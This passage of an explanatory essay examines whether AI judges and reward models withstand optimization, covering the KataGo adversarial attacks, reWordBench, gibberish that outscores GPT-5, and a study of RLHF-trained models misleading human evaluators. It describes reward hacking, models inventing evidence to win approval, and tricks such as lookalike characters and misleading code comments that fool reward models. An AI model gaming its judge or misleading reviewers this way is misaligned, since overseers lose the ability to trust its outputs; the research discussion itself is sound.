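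*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) froze KataGo and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to beat it. This attacker could make only legal moves and had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It started from random weights, partly to steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a stronger Go player. Since a random network almost always loses to a strong one, the attacker first played early versions of KataGo and then later ones, with more and more search.

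The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After KataGo was patched with a hand-written rule about passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a deeper flaw. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

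More search reduced the attacker's win rate only slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Amateurs beat the attacker, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without learning to play well. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Several other leading programs share the flaw, and people have since beaten them with the same method.

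This is strong evidence that superhuman average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### What defences achieved in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For each, they measured how often existing attackers won, then trained new attackers against the defended program.

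| Defence | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins by a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training games | None by the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 2.5% by the original attacker, at 512 visits | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the added positions in December 2022, after learning of the attack. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from them, and later a few tenths of a percent did. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 version had trained on more of these positions, including some from that attacker's games, and lost 56% of games to the next attacker. The percentages therefore reflect the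 strength of each attacker as well as the strength of the defence. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

In the nine-round defence, each new version of the program learned to beat every attacker it had met. The last attacker still won 42% of games, using 26% as much training compute as the defended program. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. All of these attackers used some form of the ring. The network seems to have learned each form separately, whereas people can teach a beginner to avoid the ring in all its forms.

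The vision transformer was used to test whether the flaw came from the convolutional networks in earlier programs. Those networks build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognize. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program was vulnerable too, which counts against that explanation. Its 78% is hard to compare with the other figures, though, because it is a weaker player. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

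Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original attacker won 70.44% of them against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But nobody had trained that attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also did well against old attackers, so a new attacker may beat the mixed network more often.

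The defences did help. Tseng and colleagues found that they increased the computing needed for a successful attack, and that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computing. But a policy in training keeps adapting to the judge until training ends, so it is not a fixed attack.

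### When the researchers expect a solution

In 2023, the FAR.AI researchers gave a 20% probability that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI on which much of the world economy would come to depend), 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it would never happen. They present these as personal judgments that don't come from a model.

"Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which the researchers intend as a low bar. A system could be tricked in every trade into giving up 10% more than it should and still pass. The forecast is therefore gloomier than it looks, since it gives an 80% chance that even this standard won't be met in time. It is also weak evidence about how accurate judges will be, because a judge could meet the standard and still have a high error rate on the outputs that optimization selects.

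They expect a late solution mainly because much more money and automated research would go into the problem once so much depended on it. They compare this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept breaking new ciphers for decades until designers produced ones that have so far resisted attack. The case that the problem will never be solved is that attacks and defences tend to improve together, and that people still fall for manipulation despite their intelligence.

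Given these odds, they would rather make training tolerate weak judges than wait for strong ones. One proposal is to periodically return the main model to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the latest judge. The judge then only has to avoid being fooled by the same trick repeatedly. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the previous one, the previous model may have been exploiting a flaw in the earlier judge.

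### How much of the argument needs an attacker

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from people who set out to cause errors, whereas ordinary training only optimizes for high scores. The FAR.AI researchers concede that the adversary might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks).

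They reply that a stupid process may be enough, because many of the algorithms that find adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool. The one-step image attack, for example, fits on a single line. But as they say in a footnote, these simple methods mostly need gradients through the network under attack. Reinforcement learning against a judge normally has only the judge's scores for whatever the policy wrote.

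The Go attack is a closer match. A standard learning algorithm found the ring strategy without being directed to it, because rings won games against a frozen opponent. A policy might find the errors of a frozen judge in much the same way. But the setup also favoured exploitation, because the attacker could query KataGo's network while planning its moves and started with no skill at Go. It had little chance of outplaying KataGo, so exploiting a flaw was the only practical way to win. By contrast, a language model that starts out competent, and is penalised for drifting from its starting point, can often raise its score by giving better answers.

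Classifier research does contain a case of exploitation without an attacker. In adversarial training, the attack algorithm acts as a helper by producing test items that the network learns to do well on. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack, it learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones, an outcome nobody wanted. The FAR.AI researchers cite a similar finding to show that training can produce a model that does well on its helper's tests without being any better.

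Their direct evidence about judges is more limited. They point out that language reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, even after developers retrain them on fresh outputs, and that developers therefore need a KL penalty. This supports the third premise, that training pushes towards a judge's errors. The "medium" rating for ability is a guess about how far a policy gets once the penalty is in place, which this evidence does not establish.

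Exploited errors also differ in how much they matter. The FAR.AI researchers imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing and, because of oddly placed stickers on road signs, 3 for circling the block. A car trained on these scores would circle the block, which is a nuisance, but still avoid crashing.

The FAR.AI researchers also grant that a judge has an advantage over a published image classifier. Developers usually keep training the judge while the policy trains, so people can correct its errors as the policy starts to exploit them. The researchers doubt that the corrections would come fast enough. Critics of the essay reply that robustness then depends on how many human labels the judge needs.

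## The case that the comparison misleads

Critics of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mainly object that developers can keep retraining a reward model while the policy trains. When the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates, people reviewing a sample of its writing give those outputs low ratings, and the retrained reward model stops scoring them highly. The policy may then find another exploit, and the cycle repeats.

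### Robustness as a question of how many labels

The critics think the reward model never needs to become robust, because developers release the policy and not the reward model. The reward model only has to score most of the policy's current outputs correctly until the next batch of labels arrives. On this view, the only drawback of a judge that is easy to fool is that it needs more labels than a robust one. The critics expect the extra labeling to be manageable, since larger models seem to learn more from each label. They add that a policy doesn't have to be very capable to find exploits of this kind, so the exploits should appear early, while companies have a commercial reason to fix them.

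How many more labels developers need depends on how well the reward model generalizes from each correction. Suppose it has 1,000 kinds of error the policy could exploit. If each batch of labels removes only one kind, removing them all takes 1,000 batches. If each batch removes half of the remaining kinds, only about one is left after ten batches.

One of the FAR.AI researchers accepted in the discussion that, for ordinary training on a reward model, the problem is a need for more labels. But he thought the difference could be as large as that between exponential and linear growth. In the bad case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human judgments. He also pointed out that adversarial training of classifiers deliberately runs the same cycle and leaves them vulnerable. The Go programs that seemed to learn each form of the ring separately also look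 like the bad case. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports better results from retraining reward models on errors that a policy had found.

He also explained why corrections might come too slowly. Training on human feedback works well today partly because it mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has. Teaching a model to outperform every person at a task would take many more training steps and labels. The critics reply that developers can keep collecting labels throughout training. They also doubt that training on feedback has to add much new ability, since a model that predicts human writing well enough may already be more capable than the writers.

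The two sides were closer on how much harm a failure would do. If the cycle never settles, the policy keeps moving from one exploit to the next and is useless, but the FAR.AI researcher thought this was probably not very dangerous. He was more concerned that rewarding bad behaviour, even for a while, might create a tendency that later training teaches the policy to hide. The critics saw no particular reason to expect this, and neither side had an experiment to settle it.

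The hope that larger models will need fewer labels has some precedent. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI notes that more computing power and data have solved problems that had resisted a decade of research. About 10,000 papers on adversarial examples have not solved robustness, so he asks whether it improves with scale as other abilities do, and whether it improves fast enough.

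Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, disagreed about much the same thing in 2018, in an exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent with any feasible amount of computing would keep odd errors that a powerful search could find. Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

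The post finds some support for Christiano in an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They altered images by up to 30 in ℓ2 distance to fool adversarially trained classifiers. Two ordinary photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130. The changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people reported seeing when they looked at the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. This suggests that the defended classifiers had come to respond to images more as people do. It also shows that people are less robust than they seem, which is a problem for the argument from labels because it relies on people to catch the errors.

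### When people cannot judge the output

The critics acknowledge that their argument assumes the policy can't fool human graders. If a proof or program is too complex for the graders, they will label some exploits as good work, and retraining will reinforce the error. More labels of the same quality won't help. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each attacked input. For slightly altered images, researchers copy the original's label. When the input can be anything, they have to ask people, who are slow and have their own blind spots.

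The FAR.AI researcher offered what he thought was the best argument for the other side. Methods for helping people judge difficult work already have to handle a person who answers "I don't know". An AI judge could learn to imitate that answer and give it for strange inputs as well as difficult ones. Developers would then break the unresolved cases into parts that people can judge. The judge would only have to recognize which strange outputs it can't grade, rather than grade them all correctly.

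He considered this easier than full robustness but still hard, because nobody has a reliable way to detect adversarial inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that many proposed detectors for images failed once attackers took them into account. The same could happen to a judge that can answer "I don't know". If that answer earns a low score, training discourages the strange outputs that the detector catches but still rewards any that it misses.

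### Search without an attacker

Quintin Pope gives the most general version of the second objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Pope argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time stays that reliable, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. He writes, "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise." He makes exceptions for users who try to manipulate a released model and for a model that has already turned out hostile.

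The way reinforcement learning works supports part of this for judges, because a judge's error has no effect if the policy never writes an output that triggers it. Suppose a run draws 256 outputs at each of 300 steps, for a total of 76,800. An exploit that the policy writes once in ten million outputs then has less than a 1% chance of appearing during the run. Lyu and colleagues' unmodified policy did not learn to exploit its judge, which fits this account.

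The protection is weaker if the exploit can develop gradually. A policy that earns slightly higher scores for longer answers will write longer ones, and an answer that was once a one-in-ten-million event may become common without any deliberate search for errors.

A commenter on Pope's post agrees that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but replies that it is still a search for whatever scores well, so developers have to think about what it will find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly argues that a function can be right about nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe if it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones. Even without an attacker, then, Pope's 99% would hold up for some judges and not for others, depending on whether their false positives score below or above right answers.

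### Training without a separate judge

Some methods train the policy on human preferences without building a reward model first. The best known is direct preference optimization, and critics of the FAR.AI essay have suggested that it removes the problem for ordinary preference training. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/τ). Solving that formula for the score gives

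r(x, y) = τ · ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + τ · ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for any two answers to one request, so it cancels when we subtract their scores. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b then depends only on how much the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. If τ is 0.25 and the policy has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the scores differ by 0.25 · ln 4, or about 0.35, which gives a 59% probability that a person prefers a. Training adjusts the policy until these predicted probabilities fit people's recorded preferences.

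In the standard version, the policy learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs. Unlike in reinforcement learning, it doesn't write new answers and try them on a judge, so it can't discover by trial and error what the judge overrates. But the FAR.AI researcher replied that the method comes from the same objective as reinforcement learning, and he suspected that it makes reward hacking implicit without eliminating it. The policy now contains the reward model, along with any errors it learns from the pairs.

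The objection also applies to only some uses of judges. Developers who use best-of-n or a model-based verifier still select outputs by a judge's score. If a language model chose the preferred answers in the training pairs, the policy inherits that model's errors.

### Designs that don't search for the highest grade

Alex Turner objects to the assumption that an advanced AI needs a judge that nobody can fool. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural." He considers an AI that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. Such an AI cares about the estimate rather than the diamonds, so any plan that makes the person overestimate is as good to it as a plan that works.

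The difficulty gets worse as the AI considers more plans, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose every plan is equally good and the grader's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The highest-rated of 10 plans is overrated by 1.5 on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by 3.2. This happens even when the grader is right on average, because choosing the highest-rated plan favours plans that the grader overrates.

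Turner would prefer to train an AI that wants diamonds. Such an AI has no reason to look for plans that would fool its own evaluation, since being fooled would get it fewer diamonds. Similarly, Pope notes that extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but people try to avoid such situations. On this view, the rewards in training have to be right only about what the AI does during training, not about every plan it could think of.

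Critics of this proposal answer that it moves the difficulty elsewhere, because developers still have to give the AI the right goal, and an AI that learns a slightly wrong goal will pursue that one. If a learned judge supplies the rewards, its errors can affect which goal the AI learns. The FAR.AI researcher agreed that a judge only needs to be robust near the current policy's behaviour, but he thought current reward models are not robust even there.

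Turner's argument is about what a trained AI aims for when it plans, so it doesn't show that today's judges will stay accurate under optimization. If anything, it is a reason not to use them for heavy best-of-n sampling, which searches for whatever the judge scores highest. But it does show that a safe AI may not require a perfect judge, if developers can limit the search or give the AI goals of its own.

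### Taking the rules of the search from the application

Gilmer and colleagues criticize the classifier research itself, and their criticism supports neither side entirely. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker could make only a norm-bounded change to a randomly chosen input. They then looked for real products an attacker might want to fool and sorted them by what the attacker could submit.

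| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | Altering a pirated boxing broadcast to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Disguising a banned person from a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
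| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Many papers justify their research with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it would be easier to knock the sign over. They want researchers to start from a real system, ask what an attacker could do to it and base their rules on the answer.

A defence that works under one set of rules for the attacker can fail completely under another. Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network withstood most norm-bounded attacks. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed any change to the background around the digit, its accuracy was 0%, although people could still read every digit. Drawing a random line across the image could also fool the network. This attack required no access to the network's weights, and half of the successful searches took about six tries or fewer.

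An even simpler method is to submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and defences that lower clean accuracy make it easier. Best-of-n resembles this attack because it selects among the generator's outputs without altering them. A defence that lowers a judge's clean accuracy could therefore do more harm than good when the judge is used for best-of-n.

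Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how to weigh the two accuracies. He argued that an error matters more if attackers can find it easily and exploit it repeatedly, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers will be present. On Mądry and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, the defence lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images and raises it by 42.3 points under the 20-step attack. It therefore improves overall accuracy if attackers supply more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of the inputs. During reinforcement learning, almost every output that a judge scores comes from a policy under optimization, which favours defending the judge. But that optimization may be much weaker than the 20-step attack.

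The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves after the attacker has a large advantage, because the defender can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. An attacker who can respond to the new defence regains the advantage. Training with fresh human labels alternates between updating the judge and updating the policy, whereas a frozen judge has to withstand everything the policy tries.

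Low adversarial accuracy under a norm limit is therefore poor evidence about judges, but the lack of a norm limit doesn't make judges safe. A policy isn't restricted to small changes to an existing answer, so it can reach errors that a norm-limited image attack could not. Gilmer and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it.

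The two sides part on four questions:

1. What changes when outputs carry meaning and there is no limit on the change? Those who expect collapse think that this freedom puts more of a judge's errors within reach. Their critics think that it also gives the policy many ways to score higher by doing better work.
2. How strong is the search against a judge? If sampling and reinforcement learning come close to a gradient attack, the record on classifiers is a fair warning. If they rarely leave the range of ordinary outputs, clean accuracy says more.
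3. Is a more accurate judge harder to fool? The critics expect larger models to need fewer corrections, while the FAR.AI researchers point to a superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player.
4. Does finding a judge's errors and training on them repair it? The argument from labels requires each correction to cover many related errors. If it covers only the error that people saw, the policy can move on to the next one.

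## What changes when outputs carry meaning and no limit is set on the change

When researchers allow only small changes to an image, its correct label stays the same, so they can count a classifier's errors without asking anyone to look at the altered images.

A language model's answer comes with no such guarantee. When a policy rewrites an answer and the judge's score goes up, the new answer may be better, worse or about as good. Suppose a judge gives an explanation of photosynthesis 6 points and a longer version 8. Someone has to read both versions to tell whether the higher score is right. It is right if the extra paragraph clears up something vague, but it is probably an error if that paragraph only repeats the first one in other words.

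Let x′ be the altered input, f(x′) the judge's verdict on it, and y(x′) the correct verdict. The judge makes an error if f(x′) ≠ y(x′). A small norm limit guarantees that y(x′) = y(x), the correct verdict on the original input. Without that guarantee, comparing f(x′) with y(x) can miscount errors in two ways. If the change alters the correct verdict and the judge gives the new one, the comparison counts a correct verdict as an error. If the judge still gives the old one, the comparison misses a real error, as when someone changes one digit in a correct solution and the judge still accepts it. To avoid both mistakes, a reference standard has to evaluate x′ afresh.

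### Text attacks that changed the right answer

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues measured how much the first mistake matters. They examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's label changes. One was TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT. The other used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidates at random and builds on the best ones. Their inventors meant both attacks to preserve the text's meaning.

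Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the altered texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. In one film review, an attack replaced a word of praise with a word of criticism, and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. This is usually counted as an error, although many readers would agree with the new label.

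The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They chose the two similarity limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows how often the attack on BERT succeeded.

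| Task | Original rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same question on more varied texts (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three sets of reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4. The rule about single words accounted for most of the fall in success. Without it, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, whereas dropping the grammar check changed the success rate by less than 2 points. On the film-review sentences, a more thorough search with the genetic algorithm used about 160 times as many queries under the strict rules but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

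Much of the collapse in these text classifiers therefore came from changes in meaning, so the original attack success rates overcount the classifiers' errors. But the strict rules may miss many real errors, because a similarity score is a crude measure and a limit of 0.98 excludes many good paraphrases along with the bad ones. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would withstand an attack that rewords whole sentences and keeps their meaning.

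Preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the right answer either. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. This exception matters a great deal for judges. They often grade clarity and style as well as content, so a paraphrase with the same meaning can deserve a different score.

### Image attacks without a limit

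Some image researchers have dropped the size limit too, and their attacks resemble optimization against a judge more closely than attacks at 8/255 do. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune varied images at random, kept the ones that a classifier was most confident about, and repeated this many times, without starting from a correctly labeled photograph. A policy in training goes through a similar cycle. The resulting images looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but leading classifiers assigned many of them to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence.

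*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown et al., 2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker may submit any picture, provided that people agree on whether it shows a bird or a bicycle. The classifier may decline to label unclear pictures, but it must never be confidently wrong. Agreement among people replaces the norm limit and serves as a reference standard. AI judges need a similar standard, but it is much harder to obtain because people often disagree about which of two essays is better.

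### Reward models on reworded answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) limits the labeling problem for reward models. It starts from RewardBench, a public test in which each request comes with a better and a worse answer, and usually alters both answers in the same way. Putting quotation marks around an answer may make it slightly worse, but if both answers get them, the better one should still win. The researchers applied 28 kinds of change and tested ten published reward models, as well as GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model prompted to act as a judge. The table shows the plain average over the ten reward models for seven of the changes. Random guessing would score 50%.

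| Change | Reward models, before | After | GPT-4o, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 88% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Shorter variable names and less spacing in programs | 91% | 86% | 99% | 95% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 87% | 83% | 85% | 82% |
| Rewording by another language model | 87% | 75% | 85% | 79% |
| Swapping the layout of the two answers to a mathematics problem | 89% | 79% | 79% | 59% |
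| Letters from other alphabets that look the same | 87% | 57% | 85% | 76% |
| Misleading comments in programs | 91% | 32% | 99% | 69% |

Replacing letters with lookalikes is the closest equivalent in text to a norm-bounded change, because a reader can't see it and the right answer stays the same. It reduced the reward models' accuracy almost to chance, although nobody had searched for the most damaging letters. A developer could undo it with a short program that converts unusual characters to their standard forms.

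The misleading comments show a weakness that depends on meaning. Each comment calls a line of the better program bad or a line of the worse program good, without changing what either program does. The reward models preferred the worse program about two times in three. Unlike the altered pixels in an image attack, an answer can contain statements about its own quality, and these can influence a judge that should be checking the quality for itself.

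The result for rewording, a fall of 8 to 16 points across the ten reward models, is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues only spot-checked whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning. RewardBench includes pairs in which the worse answer has a subtle fault, and rewording could remove that fault or add one to the better answer. Some of the 12 points lost may therefore come from labels that rewording made wrong, as in the attacks that Morris and colleagues examined.

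Even at face value, a fall from 87% to 75% is far milder than the near-total collapse of Mądry and colleagues' undefended image classifier. But the comparison makes the reward models look more robust than they are, because Wu and colleagues applied the same fixed changes to every model and didn't search for the wording that each one handled worst. They expect a targeted search to do more damage. They also found that some changes moved the scores a lot while leaving the ranking of answers mostly intact, which could make reinforcement learning unstable, since it trains on the scores.

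### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) did run a targeted search in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the same test. They switched off the KL penalty and let the policy's output leave natural language. The policy received only the reward model's scores, not its weights. They then compared 800 responses to 100 requests with answers from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and with random sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write). They repeated the experiment on a second reward model from the same developer, whose scores are on a different scale.

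| Responses | Mean score, first reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, second reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, first setting | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, second setting | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The average score for the first setting is 16 points higher than the average for GPT-5. By the usual training formula for reward models, a lead that large would mean that a person has only about a one in ten million chance of preferring the GPT-5 answer. Yet the winning responses are strings of unrelated fragments from many languages. Anyone can see that they don't answer the request, so the experiment needs no careful reference standard.

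Random tokens scored far below ordinary answers, so the reward model does not simply give high scores to anything unlike its training data. In the second setting, the policy's responses to the first reward model's requests were also gibberish before training, and they averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5 only 1.1% of the time. After training, they always beat it. High-scoring strings are rare even among strange ones, and the policy found them by training on the scores. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between searched and random changes to images.

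The errors can also depend on specific features of the text. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the first setting to the first 1,792 of their 2,048 tokens, the average score was about +7, well below that of the GPT-5 answers. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised it above +30. A length limit would have stopped these responses, but a policy trained under that limit might have found others.

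The result shows that a leading reward model has extreme errors and that a search using only its scores can find them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which usually includes a KL penalty.

### Which errors a reader or a filter would catch

Removing the limit on changes exposes a judge to many more kinds of error, mainly because outputs can then vary in many more ways. An unrestricted output can be in any language or none, of any length, and about anything, and a judge's training data can cover only a small part of this variety. The increase in the number of possible inputs matters less, because that number was already enormous. Under a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can be set to up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3,780 versions of a single picture, but all of those versions look alike.

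On the other hand, many of the new errors are easy to notice. A person would reject Zhang and colleagues' gibberish at a glance, and a program probably could too, because language models assign a very low probability to random-looking text.

The KL penalty, which is τ times the divergence, uses the same fact. Suppose a policy learns to give the same string of gibberish every time. The string contains 100 tokens to which the starting policy would each have given a probability of one in a thousand, and the rest adds nothing to the divergence because it is repetitive and easy to predict. The divergence is 100 × 6.9, or about 690 nats. With τ = 0.1, the penalty is 69 points, far more than the 26 points by which the policy in the second setting beat GPT-5, so training with that penalty would make the gibberish a losing choice.

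The same penalty is small for an error that reads like normal text. If the starting policy gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times, giving it every time adds a total penalty of 6.9 nats, or 0.7 points. If the judge overrates that answer by even one point, the policy still gets a higher net score by giving it.

A filter can still help a lot when the search is short. In the earlier example where false positives outscore every right answer, best-of-n with 500 samples picks a false positive 99.3% of the time. If a filter removes 99% of false positives, that rate drops to 4.9%. With 10,000 samples it rises back to 63%, and all the false positives picked are ones the filter missed. Researchers have also trained attackers to write only readable text, which a filter for gibberish would let through.

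### Wrong answers that read well

People are much less likely to catch a wrong answer when it is fluent and well argued. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes this problem worse. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

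People then judged the outputs of each model before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The reference standards were stricter, since three to five readers with no time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

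| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate, before | After | People's false-positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

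Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but it raised people's approval of them by 6 to 14 points. In the first row, people misjudged more than half of the answers. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote but failed others.

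In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of this effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the increases in the table are weaker evidence than they first appear that optimization against a judge can defeat the human readers who are meant to catch its errors, and they no longer reliably estimate how far ordinary training leads a model to mislead people.

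The criticism concerns reinforcement learning, so it affects the figures from before that stage less. No model had yet learned to raise its score with a persuasive argument, but people given three minutes per question still accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers to the reading questions. If a policy's errors look like these, people who review its outputs under similar time pressure will label many of the errors as good work.

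More careful checking can expose such errors, but it takes a lot of work. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with the 34 in the reference standard. Developers can tell that a policy has begun to write gibberish by glancing at a sample of its outputs, but to detect convincing wrong answers, they need to check the outputs that the judge scores highest against a reference standard that is clearly better than a quick reading.

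## How strong the search against a judge is

An error in a judge does harm only if the search for high scores reaches an output that triggers it. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that outscored GPT-5, but they let the policy write text that wasn't natural language and removed the penalty for doing so. Most developers restrict the search more. Experiments on judges use four main kinds of search, which differ in the information they use and the outputs they can reach.

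| Search | Information from the judge | What it looks for | Outputs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | High scores for bad outputs | Any tokens, but often only as an addition to a fixed text |
| Policy trained to cause errors | Scores, plus a second estimate of quality | Undeserved high scores | Anything the policy can learn to write |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Scores | High scores | Anything the policy can learn to write, unless a KL penalty makes it too costly |
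| Best-of-n | Scores of n outputs | The highest score | Whatever the starting policy writes in n attempts |

Gradient search gets far more information from each step than reinforcement learning does against a judge that only accepts or rejects. For a CIFAR-10 picture, one gradient contains 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. The judge gives a single yes or no for a whole answer, so reinforcement learning with 256 answers per step takes 300 steps to collect 76,800 verdicts. A gradient attack on one picture gets as many numbers in 25 steps.

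### The cost of reaching a rare output

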